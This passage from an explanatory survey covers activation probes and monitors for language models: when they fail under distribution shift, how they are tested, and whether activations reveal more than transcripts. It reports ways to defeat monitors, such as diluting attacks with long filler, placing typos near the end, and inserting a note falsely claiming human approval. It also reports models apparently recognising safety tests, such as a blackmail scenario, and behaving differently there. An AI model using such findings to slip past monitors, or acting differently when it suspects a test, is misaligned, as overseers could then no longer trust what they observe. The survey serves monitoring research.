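The rows of Q are the directions that encode the check, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. The first term removes the known prompt's value for the check, and the second inserts the new prompt's value. Suppose the new prompt asks about a $5 item and limits of $2 and $8, so the price is above the lower limit. A known prompt asks about a $1 item and limits of $3 and $9, and the model correctly answers "No". After the transplant, the lower-limit check should be "yes", and the answer should change to "Yes". If the transplant gives the predicted answer for nine of ten known prompts, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model has not computed the check properly for the new prompt, so its answer is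 less likely to be right.

On the original price questions, the causal method had an AUROC of 0.91, slightly below the 0.96 of an ordinary probe on the last token. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and the causal method only to 0.86. The causal method did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks. On one of the other two, which used longer prompts about Harry Potter, the model's confidence in its answer did better than the causal method, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.86.

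These tests changed the wording, language or format of a task, but not the task itself. A causal variable can carry over to a new task only if it is also involved in that task. Checking whether a price is above a limit might also help with questions about ages or temperatures, but not with naming a capital city. The only structure Huang and colleagues could assume across the 57 subjects in MMLU was the multiple-choice format. On those questions their method scored 0.79, slightly below the model's own confidence at 0.81.

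The method therefore requires researchers to know a lot about the task beforehand. They must propose the intermediate steps, build pairs of prompts that reveal where the model represents them, and know how to recognise the answer in its output. The method does not need examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage when errors are rare. But a variable can strongly affect the answer and still predict errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found such variables in early layers. These variables probably predict errors poorly because the model computes them correctly whether or not it later makes a mistake.

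A step in which the model checks its own answer would be a more promising candidate for a signal shared across tasks. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for one in a model trained on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from verifying its solutions. They found similar components in the model they had started from and in a general reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but did not test whether those components could predict errors on other tasks.

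## What happens to a monitor when the text differs from its training data?

Probes for correctness often fail when the task changes. A probe can also fail on the task it was trained for if the form of the text is unfamiliar. For example, a developer might train it on short, tidy messages, while users paste in whole codebases, hold long conversations and make typos. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the data a monitor is used on differs from its training data. How much a shift reduces a probe's accuracy depends largely on which tokens the probe reads and how it combines them.

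### Long prompts dilute a brief signal

Kramár and colleagues had this problem with their probes for cyberattack requests. The short attack prompts in their data had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million. To test long prompts, they padded short requests with code from GitHub repositories until the prompts approached that limit. They put the attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

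The simplest probe in their comparison gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) × sum of w·h(j) over all n tokens

A probe that averages its scores over every token in the prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. To see why, suppose that an attack takes up 20 tokens that score 4 each, that every other token scores −0.5, and that the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (80 − 40)/100 = 0.4, which raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 20 tokens add 80 to a total of about −450,000, so the average is almost exactly −0.5 and the probe raises no alarm.

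An attention probe gives more weight to relevant tokens, but enough filler can still outweigh them. Suppose it gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The attack then has 99.6% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 2.2% in the long one, where the score falls to about −0.4. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.0% on long ordinary prompts. These results contradict their statement at one point that such probes raise too many alarms on long prompts.

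Dilution can affect text monitors too. *LongGuard* (2026) measured six safety classifiers' attention to an unsafe passage when they gave their verdict. As harmless filler lengthened the text from about 250 tokens to 32,000, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the filler, the attention was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not cause the drop.

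### Probes that look for a peak

One remedy is to take the highest score instead of the average. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own weights v, and adds up their maximums:

score = sum over heads of the highest v·y(j) among all tokens

Here y(j) is a token's activation after a small neural network has processed it. In the example above, the highest token score is 4 however long the prompt is.

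But a longer prompt also gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 100-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The MultiMax probe wrongly flagged 7.8% of long ordinary prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of them.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design for further work. It takes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest average. If the weights are equal, one harmless token that scores 4 among nine that score −0.5 gives a window average of −0.05, which raises no alarm. A window entirely inside the 20-token attack still averages 4.

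The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own.

The table shows the results in percent. The rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn harmless security talks flagged |
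|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Highest window average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
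| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The window design and AlphaEvolve's design largely solved the length problem without training on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The design also mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and picking the best one typically reduced the weighted error by 0.003, while moving from the averaging probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039.

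Better designs helped less with the other shifts. The window probe missed 26.3% of the attacks that built up over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, a kind absent from its training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work broadly. No monitor was best under every shift, and the differences between the top designs were within the margin of error.

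### A conversation can reverse a reading

In a long conversation, the meaning of a probe's reading may also change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They tracked how well it did so with a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

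The question adds 3 to the margin if the factual answer scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are swapped.

The margin became negative when a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should reverse its answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe would have to distinguish the facts from the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one in which a model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

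The margin stayed about the same for basic science questions in both conversations, but it turned negative for questions about the topic under discussion, even with the improved probe. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about the chakra conversation, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The probe may therefore have correctly identified which position the model was taking, even though it was wrong about the facts.

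Another experiment supports this interpretation. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed what it knows. They tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weak or absent in smaller Gemma models. Even so, a truth probe that passes every test on single questions could give reversed readings late in a long conversation.

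### A typo at the wrong token

Typing mistakes are a much smaller change, and a model usually understands the message anyway. But David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a single wrong letter turned the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average in three models, without much change in its length. An activation of length R that turns by an angle θ moves a distance of

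2R × sin(θ/2)

At an angle of 50°, the activation moves by 85% of its own length. About ten tokens after the typo, the angle had fallen to less than 15% of its value at the typo.

A probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to edits near the end of a message. David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts, using about 168,000 examples from 29 datasets. They made small edits to the test prompts, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark, changing an average of 3.3 characters per prompt. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting only the AUROC would have hidden most of the decline in detection.

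A more complex classifier reading the same token lost just as much, which suggests that the problem is where the probe reads. Probes that pooled the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. But when the researchers put a typo in every second word, the catch rate fell by about 4 points for the attention and MultiMax probes and 7 for the last-token probe. It fell by 17 points for a neural network that averaged its scores over all tokens, since averaging can dilute the effect of one bad token but not of hundreds.

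David and colleagues tried two ways to protect the last-token probe. Adding random typos to its training data reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Reading slightly later worked better. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, took the reading at the end of that text, and then discarded the text so that it would not affect the model's reply. By that point the disturbance had mostly faded, and the loss was 0.6 points.

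These typos sometimes changed the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the models' replies to clean and altered prompts and judged that the models had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of cases. But with a typo in every second word, only 50% to 76% of the replies were equivalent, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. In some cases the typos led a model to comply with a harmful request it had refused before.

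Unusual wording may also weaken the information in the activations, in which case a better probe would not help. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text, but the probes' AUROC still fell as the statements became less like the text the models were probably trained on. It fell even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

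Changing the language harms some monitors less than others. Dong and colleagues' probes for inserted instructions worked well in Chinese when trained in English, and vice versa. This may be because recognising an instruction in a tool result depends less on exact wording than judging whether a statement is true does.

### The same text on different hardware settings

Activations can also differ when the text is identical. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Lower-precision number formats round more coarsely.

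In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes judged whether a film review was positive or whether a text message was spam. Khatri then tested them with batch sizes and number formats different from those used in training.

On prompts, rounding differences changed accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points and changed 0.076% of individual verdicts, or about one in 1,300. Rounding had a larger effect during generation because it could change the words the model wrote. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide between them, and everything after that point may differ. With bfloat16, a common low-precision format, changing the batch size caused 25% of the runs to produce a different token by the twentieth generated token.

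At that token, 2.8% of all verdicts differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the checked tokens matched and 12.9% where they had diverged. Most of the differences therefore came from different text, not from rounding in the activations. With 32-bit precision and only the batch size changed, none of 201,960 verdicts differed.

Average accuracy hides most of these changes because they cancel out. Suppose a probe gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. In a second run, 14 of its right verdicts become wrong and 13 of its wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.9%, although 27 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's results for the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and the average change in accuracy was 0.31 points. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular user would have set off an alarm has to compare the runs case by case.

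Khatri's tasks were easy, and the batches were small for a commercial service. Safety monitors often judge borderline cases and use strict thresholds, so their verdicts may change more often.

The monitored model can also change. For example, further training shifted the direction Nabi used to separate recall questions from reasoning questions. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies this problem for monitors in two open models, including versions with compressed weights, but doesn't identify which directions shift. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that models can also partly alter their own activations when instructed to.

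### How much variety does the training data need?

Real examples of misuse are scarce, so developers often have a language model write training conversations. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied how many of these conversations a probe needs for each of three targets: high-stakes conversations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each target has four to six kinds of test conversation. These include medical notes and records of tool use for high-stakes conversations, and needless refusals and answers that contradict a document the user supplied for instruction following.

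Checkervarty trained probes for Gemma-3-27B on 10 to 590 synthetic examples and fitted a curve to the results:

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of examples, L is the curve's starting level, U is the level it rises towards, and k sets its steepness. The probe has made half of its possible gain when n reaches m. The median m was 22 for both high-stakes conversations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

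The difference between instruction following and the other targets comes mainly from how much one kind of example teaches a probe about the others. Probes trained on one kind of synthetic high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction following. The figures for real conversations were lower, at 0.87 and 0.59 respectively. How hard each target is to learn explains little of the difference. When a probe was trained only on the kind of conversation it would face in the test, m was about 11 for instruction following and 7 for each of the other targets.

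A developer can measure this transfer before seeing any real traffic. If the training data has K kinds of conversation, and T is the average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, Checkervarty estimates the extra data needed as

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If examples of one kind fully cover the rest, T is 1 and R is 1. If transfer is no better than guessing, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so each kind needs its own full set of examples. For instruction following, with six kinds and T at 0.80, the formula gives an R of 3, but the measured value was about 5. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations and 8 of 13 with synthetic ones, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many examples are needed.

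Adding training examples does not help a probe if they don't resemble the text it will monitor. When the model writing the training data was given only a general description of instruction following, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 after 590 examples. When its prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test, they averaged 0.84. Probes trained on the test distributions reached 0.98. Knowing what real traffic looks like therefore helps a developer a good deal, but this is hard to know before a monitor is in use.

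### Asking the model to classify the text first

Another way to improve a probe on unfamiliar text is to change the activations it reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used the existing method of adding text after the user's message, but their text was an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, before the model answers. Tillman and Mossing (2025) had already found that task instructions helped probes on a version of GPT-4o, and David and Fomin wanted to know which part of the instruction was responsible for the improvement.

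Each probe was tested on datasets not used to train it. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the message as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

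Asking for a classification helped even when the labels were meaningless, but their meaning mattered more at a strict threshold. With false alarms held at 1%, the instruction with the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised the catch rate on Llama from about 31% to 51%, while the one with "A" and "B" lowered it to about 23%. On Gemma, both instructions helped, but the meaningful labels helped more.

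David and Fomin found a possible reason why classification did better in Gemma's activations. For each source of attacks, they calculated the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average malicious one. Without added text, these directions had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification instruction raised it to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources was more likely to work on another. But adding any kind of text produced most of the improvement in how well the direction transferred, so this can't fully explain the advantage of classification.

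The gains were smallest where the original probe was already good, as on Qwen. Half of the attacks still got past the improved Llama probe at the 1% setting. The test data were all chat-style prompts, so the method may not work as well on long documents or agents' tool calls.

### What a sound test set contains

Randomly splitting examples into training and test sets doesn't reveal most failures on text that differs from the training data, because both sets come from the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared random splits with a stricter method that trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. On 18 datasets, a linear probe for malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

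Some of the datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising the source. If every email in the training data is harmless, a probe may learn to treat email formatting as a sign of safety. Fomin could identify a prompt's source from its activations 89% of the time. But removing the directions that identified the source did not close the gap, so this shortcut may not fully explain it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also tests probes on unseen datasets and warns that near-perfect scores on familiar data are too optimistic. According to David and Fomin, it found that such probes learn trigger words and patterns of phrasing.

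Text from a new source can hurt a monitor's performance more than realistic typos do. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the AUROC of their five probe designs fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even on unaltered text. A sound test set therefore needs unseen sources, with a separate result for each. In David and Fomin's study, the instruction to read carefully raised the AUROC for Llama from 0.80 to 0.89 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on another, although it had almost no effect on average.

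A monitor needs separate tests on tasks that weren't in its training data, because signals of correctness often fail to carry over from one kind of question to another. Tests on long texts should include harmless texts as well as attacks, or a probe that flags every long text will look perfect. Kramár and colleagues built their harmless and attack texts in a similar way and varied where the attack appeared. They chose their thresholds using data that was not part of the final test.

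The test set should also contain harmless texts that closely resemble the target. Kramár and colleagues included questions about how past security breaches had worked and requests to check code for weaknesses. Their window probe flagged these far more often than it flagged ordinary short prompts. In most of the tests for harmful replies, Checkervarty paired each user message with a harmful reply and a harmless one. A probe that recognised only the topic would score 0.5 on these pairs.

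## Do activations tell a monitor anything that the transcript does not?

A language model computes its activations from the text it receives, so anyone who runs the same model on exactly the same text will get the same activations, apart from rounding. Even a probe that works well on unfamiliar data might therefore only be a fast way to detect what a reader could learn from the text. In that case, a developer could give the transcript to a good text monitor and ignore the activations.

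Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned a version of this objection into a theorem. They used mutual information, which measures how much the activations R reduce uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before looking at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards, both in bits. If half of all prompts contain an attack, H(T) is 1 bit. If one can always tell from the activations whether a prompt contains an attack, H(T | R) is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. Processing the sentence S can lose information about T but can't add any, so the activations contain no more information about T than S does. Different sentences almost always produce different activations, so in principle one could also recover the sentence from the activations. Therefore,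 I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The theorem assumes a perfect reader. The text "Is 8,633 a prime number?" determines the answer, but a reader who can't factorise 8,633 still learns something from seeing someone else's calculation. Pimentel and colleagues accept that activations may make information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define that ease more rigorously. The theorem also concerns properties of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. A monitor often has to predict something about the model, such as whether it will remember a fact, and that depends on weights that the transcript doesn't contain. In practice, activations are worth reading if they let a monitor do better than a capable reader of the transcript.

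A high score from activations can mislead unless it is compared with a score from the text alone. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The activations of BERT, an early language model, reduced it to 0.23 bits, but a fixed list of numbers for each word, which ignores the rest of the sentence, reduced it to 0.39 bits. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the fixed lists did at least as well as BERT.

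### Control tasks

An early form of the worry was that a probe might learn a task by itself, which is what the random-label check mentioned earlier tests for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. In their control version of part-of-speech tagging, "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

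selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy on the real task was little evidence of what the activations contained.

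Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

Pimentel and colleagues object that Hewitt and Liang's measure favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They would always choose the most accurate probe, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe, which scored 74.48% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang's measure would have ranked it as the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*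 (2026) points out that memorising is less of a danger when researchers get a direction by subtracting averages on one dataset and score it on another. It adds a second control, which replaces the probe's direction with random ones.

Control tasks can show that a probe has not simply memorised its labels, but they do not answer the main objection to using probes for monitoring, which is that a probe may detect only what any reader would see. Hewitt and Liang's highly selective probe, for example, told nouns from verbs, which people can also do by reading the text.

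### Removing the telltale words

If a probe relies on evidence in the text, removing that evidence should make the probe less accurate. *The Illusion of Intent* tested this on linear probes for malicious intent, which had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary data. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC to below 0.10 across several models. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the remaining text must have misled the probes into usually scoring benign text higher than malicious text.

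Deleting words can also make a prompt odd or less clearly malicious, so the collapse doesn't prove that the activations held nothing else. It does show that these probes had learned to rely on the deleted words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a milder result. On prompts written to defeat keyword matching, its probes for harmful requests clearly beat a classifier given only the words. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, and the paper concludes that the probes read beyond the words "only partly".

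### Could a reader of the text have written the description?

Activation verbalisers face the same objection, because their descriptions may reflect the text or the verbaliser's own knowledge more than anything the target model computed. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tests that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalisers. A typical question is about the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues' method answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and the same model did equally well when given the text and the question but no activations. Ministral-8B scored 61% with Pan and colleagues' method and 68% without activations.

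Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most kinds of question, answering from this imperfect reconstruction worked about as well as using the verbaliser, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the text and answering from it. When the verbaliser had information that the target model lacked, it often used that information to answer. An answer produced this way reveals nothing about the target, even if it is correct.

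A harder test is to predict what would have changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example in which Gemma-3-27B explained some code. In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had misled it.

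Karvonen and colleagues had AI agents find thousands of such behaviours, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and test possible causes by editing the prompt. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points.

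In some runs, Opus 4.8 could use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model. Replacing Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

The tools sometimes improved predictions, for example by revealing a memorised association, but misleading or incomplete outputs cancelled out these gains. The outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's descriptions gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

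Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools alter prompts or activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus 4.8 had to predict. For these behaviours, anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see how the model responds. They regard their result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases, where no such check exists.

### Replaying the same conversation

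Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) isolated the contribution of the activations more directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They kept the model and the type of monitor the same and varied only the computation available to the monitor. In their main task, models judged stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answered A for yes or B for no, without written reasoning.

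The researchers ran each question with and without the hint, and kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint. They then labelled each case:

y = 1 if the model gave the other answer without the hint

y = 0 if the model gave the hinted answer without it too

The monitor received only the run with the hint. All of these runs ended in the hinted answer, so the answer alone could not reveal the label. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

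The monitor was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the target model. It switched on only after the model had answered, when a new message asked whether the answer would have changed without the hint. The adapter could use the model's stored computation at every layer and token, so the researchers did not have to choose a layer. To check that it could read the model's internals, they either added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it. The monitor learned to distinguish the two cases, although the text did not reveal which was which.

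Oldfield and colleagues then trained separate monitors on three altered replays of each conversation, always using the labels from the original run:

- a paraphrase, in which another model had reworded the user's message
- the exact words, but with the whole conversation packed into a single user message
- the exact words in the original format, after a notice that this was a replay

The table gives the AUROC for each monitor, along with a simple baseline, the answer margin.

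| Model | Answer margin | Paraphrase | Single message | Replay notice | Original computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Monitors with the original computation did best in all four models, but their lead over the best altered replay was at most 0.014, and for Gemma-4-12B it was too small to distinguish from zero. Losing the exact wording lowered scores much more, by 0.07 to 0.10.

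These results do not show that an ordinary text monitor would have done as well. Every replay went through the target model, so its weights helped produce whatever the monitor used. The study did not test a separate language model reading the transcript. The closest comparison, asking the target model the same question without training it, gave an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.80.

Oldfield and colleagues reconstructed even the "original" computation by running the exact tokens through the model again instead of saving the first run. They found that on Qwen3-14B this worked almost as well as using the live activations. A developer who keeps the exact transcript and the weights can therefore recover the activations later, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument would suggest, but an outsider who has only the transcript can't.

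### The answer margin and the close calls

The answer margin requires no training. It compares the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the hinted answer had a probability of 0.55 and the other answer 0.45, the margin is −0.20. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is −4.60. The first case scores higher because the model only narrowly preferred the hinted answer, so the hint is more likely to have changed its answer. This simple calculation beat the monitors trained on paraphrases in all four models. The transcript doesn't contain these probabilities, but they are part of the model's ordinary output, so a developer can get them without a probe.

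The margin was less reliable in a second task, in which an agent decided whether to accept a proposed code change. A note inserted into the tool's result falsely said that a human had already approved the change. For Qwen3-14B, the margin scored 0.56 and the monitor with the original computation scored 0.94. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, an inconclusive difference. Oldfield and colleagues could not use the two larger models in this task because they nearly always accepted or nearly always rejected the changes.

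In both tasks, the original computation helped more when rewording the input changed the label. Since the model had to follow the hint in both versions, a changed label means that the rewording flipped the answer it gives without the hint. Such close calls made up 13% to 18% of the test cases in the sycophancy task. Every monitor did worse on them, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Monitors with the original computation still scored highest on average in every model, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. This may be because close calls depend on small details of how the model processed the text, which an altered replay may disturb, but Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to have established the reason.

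In another experiment, monitors for Qwen3-14B received only the run without the hint and predicted whether a hint would have changed the answer. The original computation improved these predictions too, so the advantage did not depend on seeing a run in which a hint changed the answer.

This setting is unusually favourable to the answer margin because each answer is a single token, so one pair of probabilities captures the whole decision. An agent task with hundreds of steps has no such pair. Switching off written reasoning also left a text monitor very little to read. With reasoning switched on, the trace might mention the hint, although the models that Chen and colleagues tested usually left it out.

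### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not appear anywhere in the text, whereas a hint is at least visible in the prompt. This suspicion matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. The strongest evidence that activations can reveal it comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

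One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious of being tested, then checked whether their measure rose or fell as expected. For each transcript, they produced descriptions for 50 random tokens of the response and had a language model grade each description for awareness of being tested. They flagged a transcript if the grader marked even one description as positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions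 by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The measure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion that it was being tested. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

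They then took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested and for a matched prompt, and steered the model by adding this difference to its activations or subtracting it. On all six evaluations in this experiment, adding the difference raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. This held even for multiple-choice tests on which the model said nothing about being tested.

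Finally, they had Claude rewrite test prompts to make them more realistic. An exam question about identifying a compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. On all eleven evaluations, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both change the text, so a text monitor might have detected the same differences. A description could mention an exam because the prompt looks like one, even if the model has drawn no conclusion from that. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations. But it also adds the idea of a test to the activations, which makes it less surprising that the verbaliser's descriptions mention one. Comparing the descriptions with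 the guesses of a text monitor that rates how artificial each scenario looks would show how much of the measure comes from the text, but none of the three manipulations includes this comparison.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also considered asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the verbaliser's descriptions because a deceptive model could lie, and because the question can prompt the model to work out something it may not have noticed during the conversation. The verbaliser receives only one activation at a time, so they think it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions.

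The percentages are useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how often the model suspects a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have a 39% chance of being flagged. The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, because 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response. Even descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark showed no sign of suspicion.

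### Unspoken reasoning about rewards

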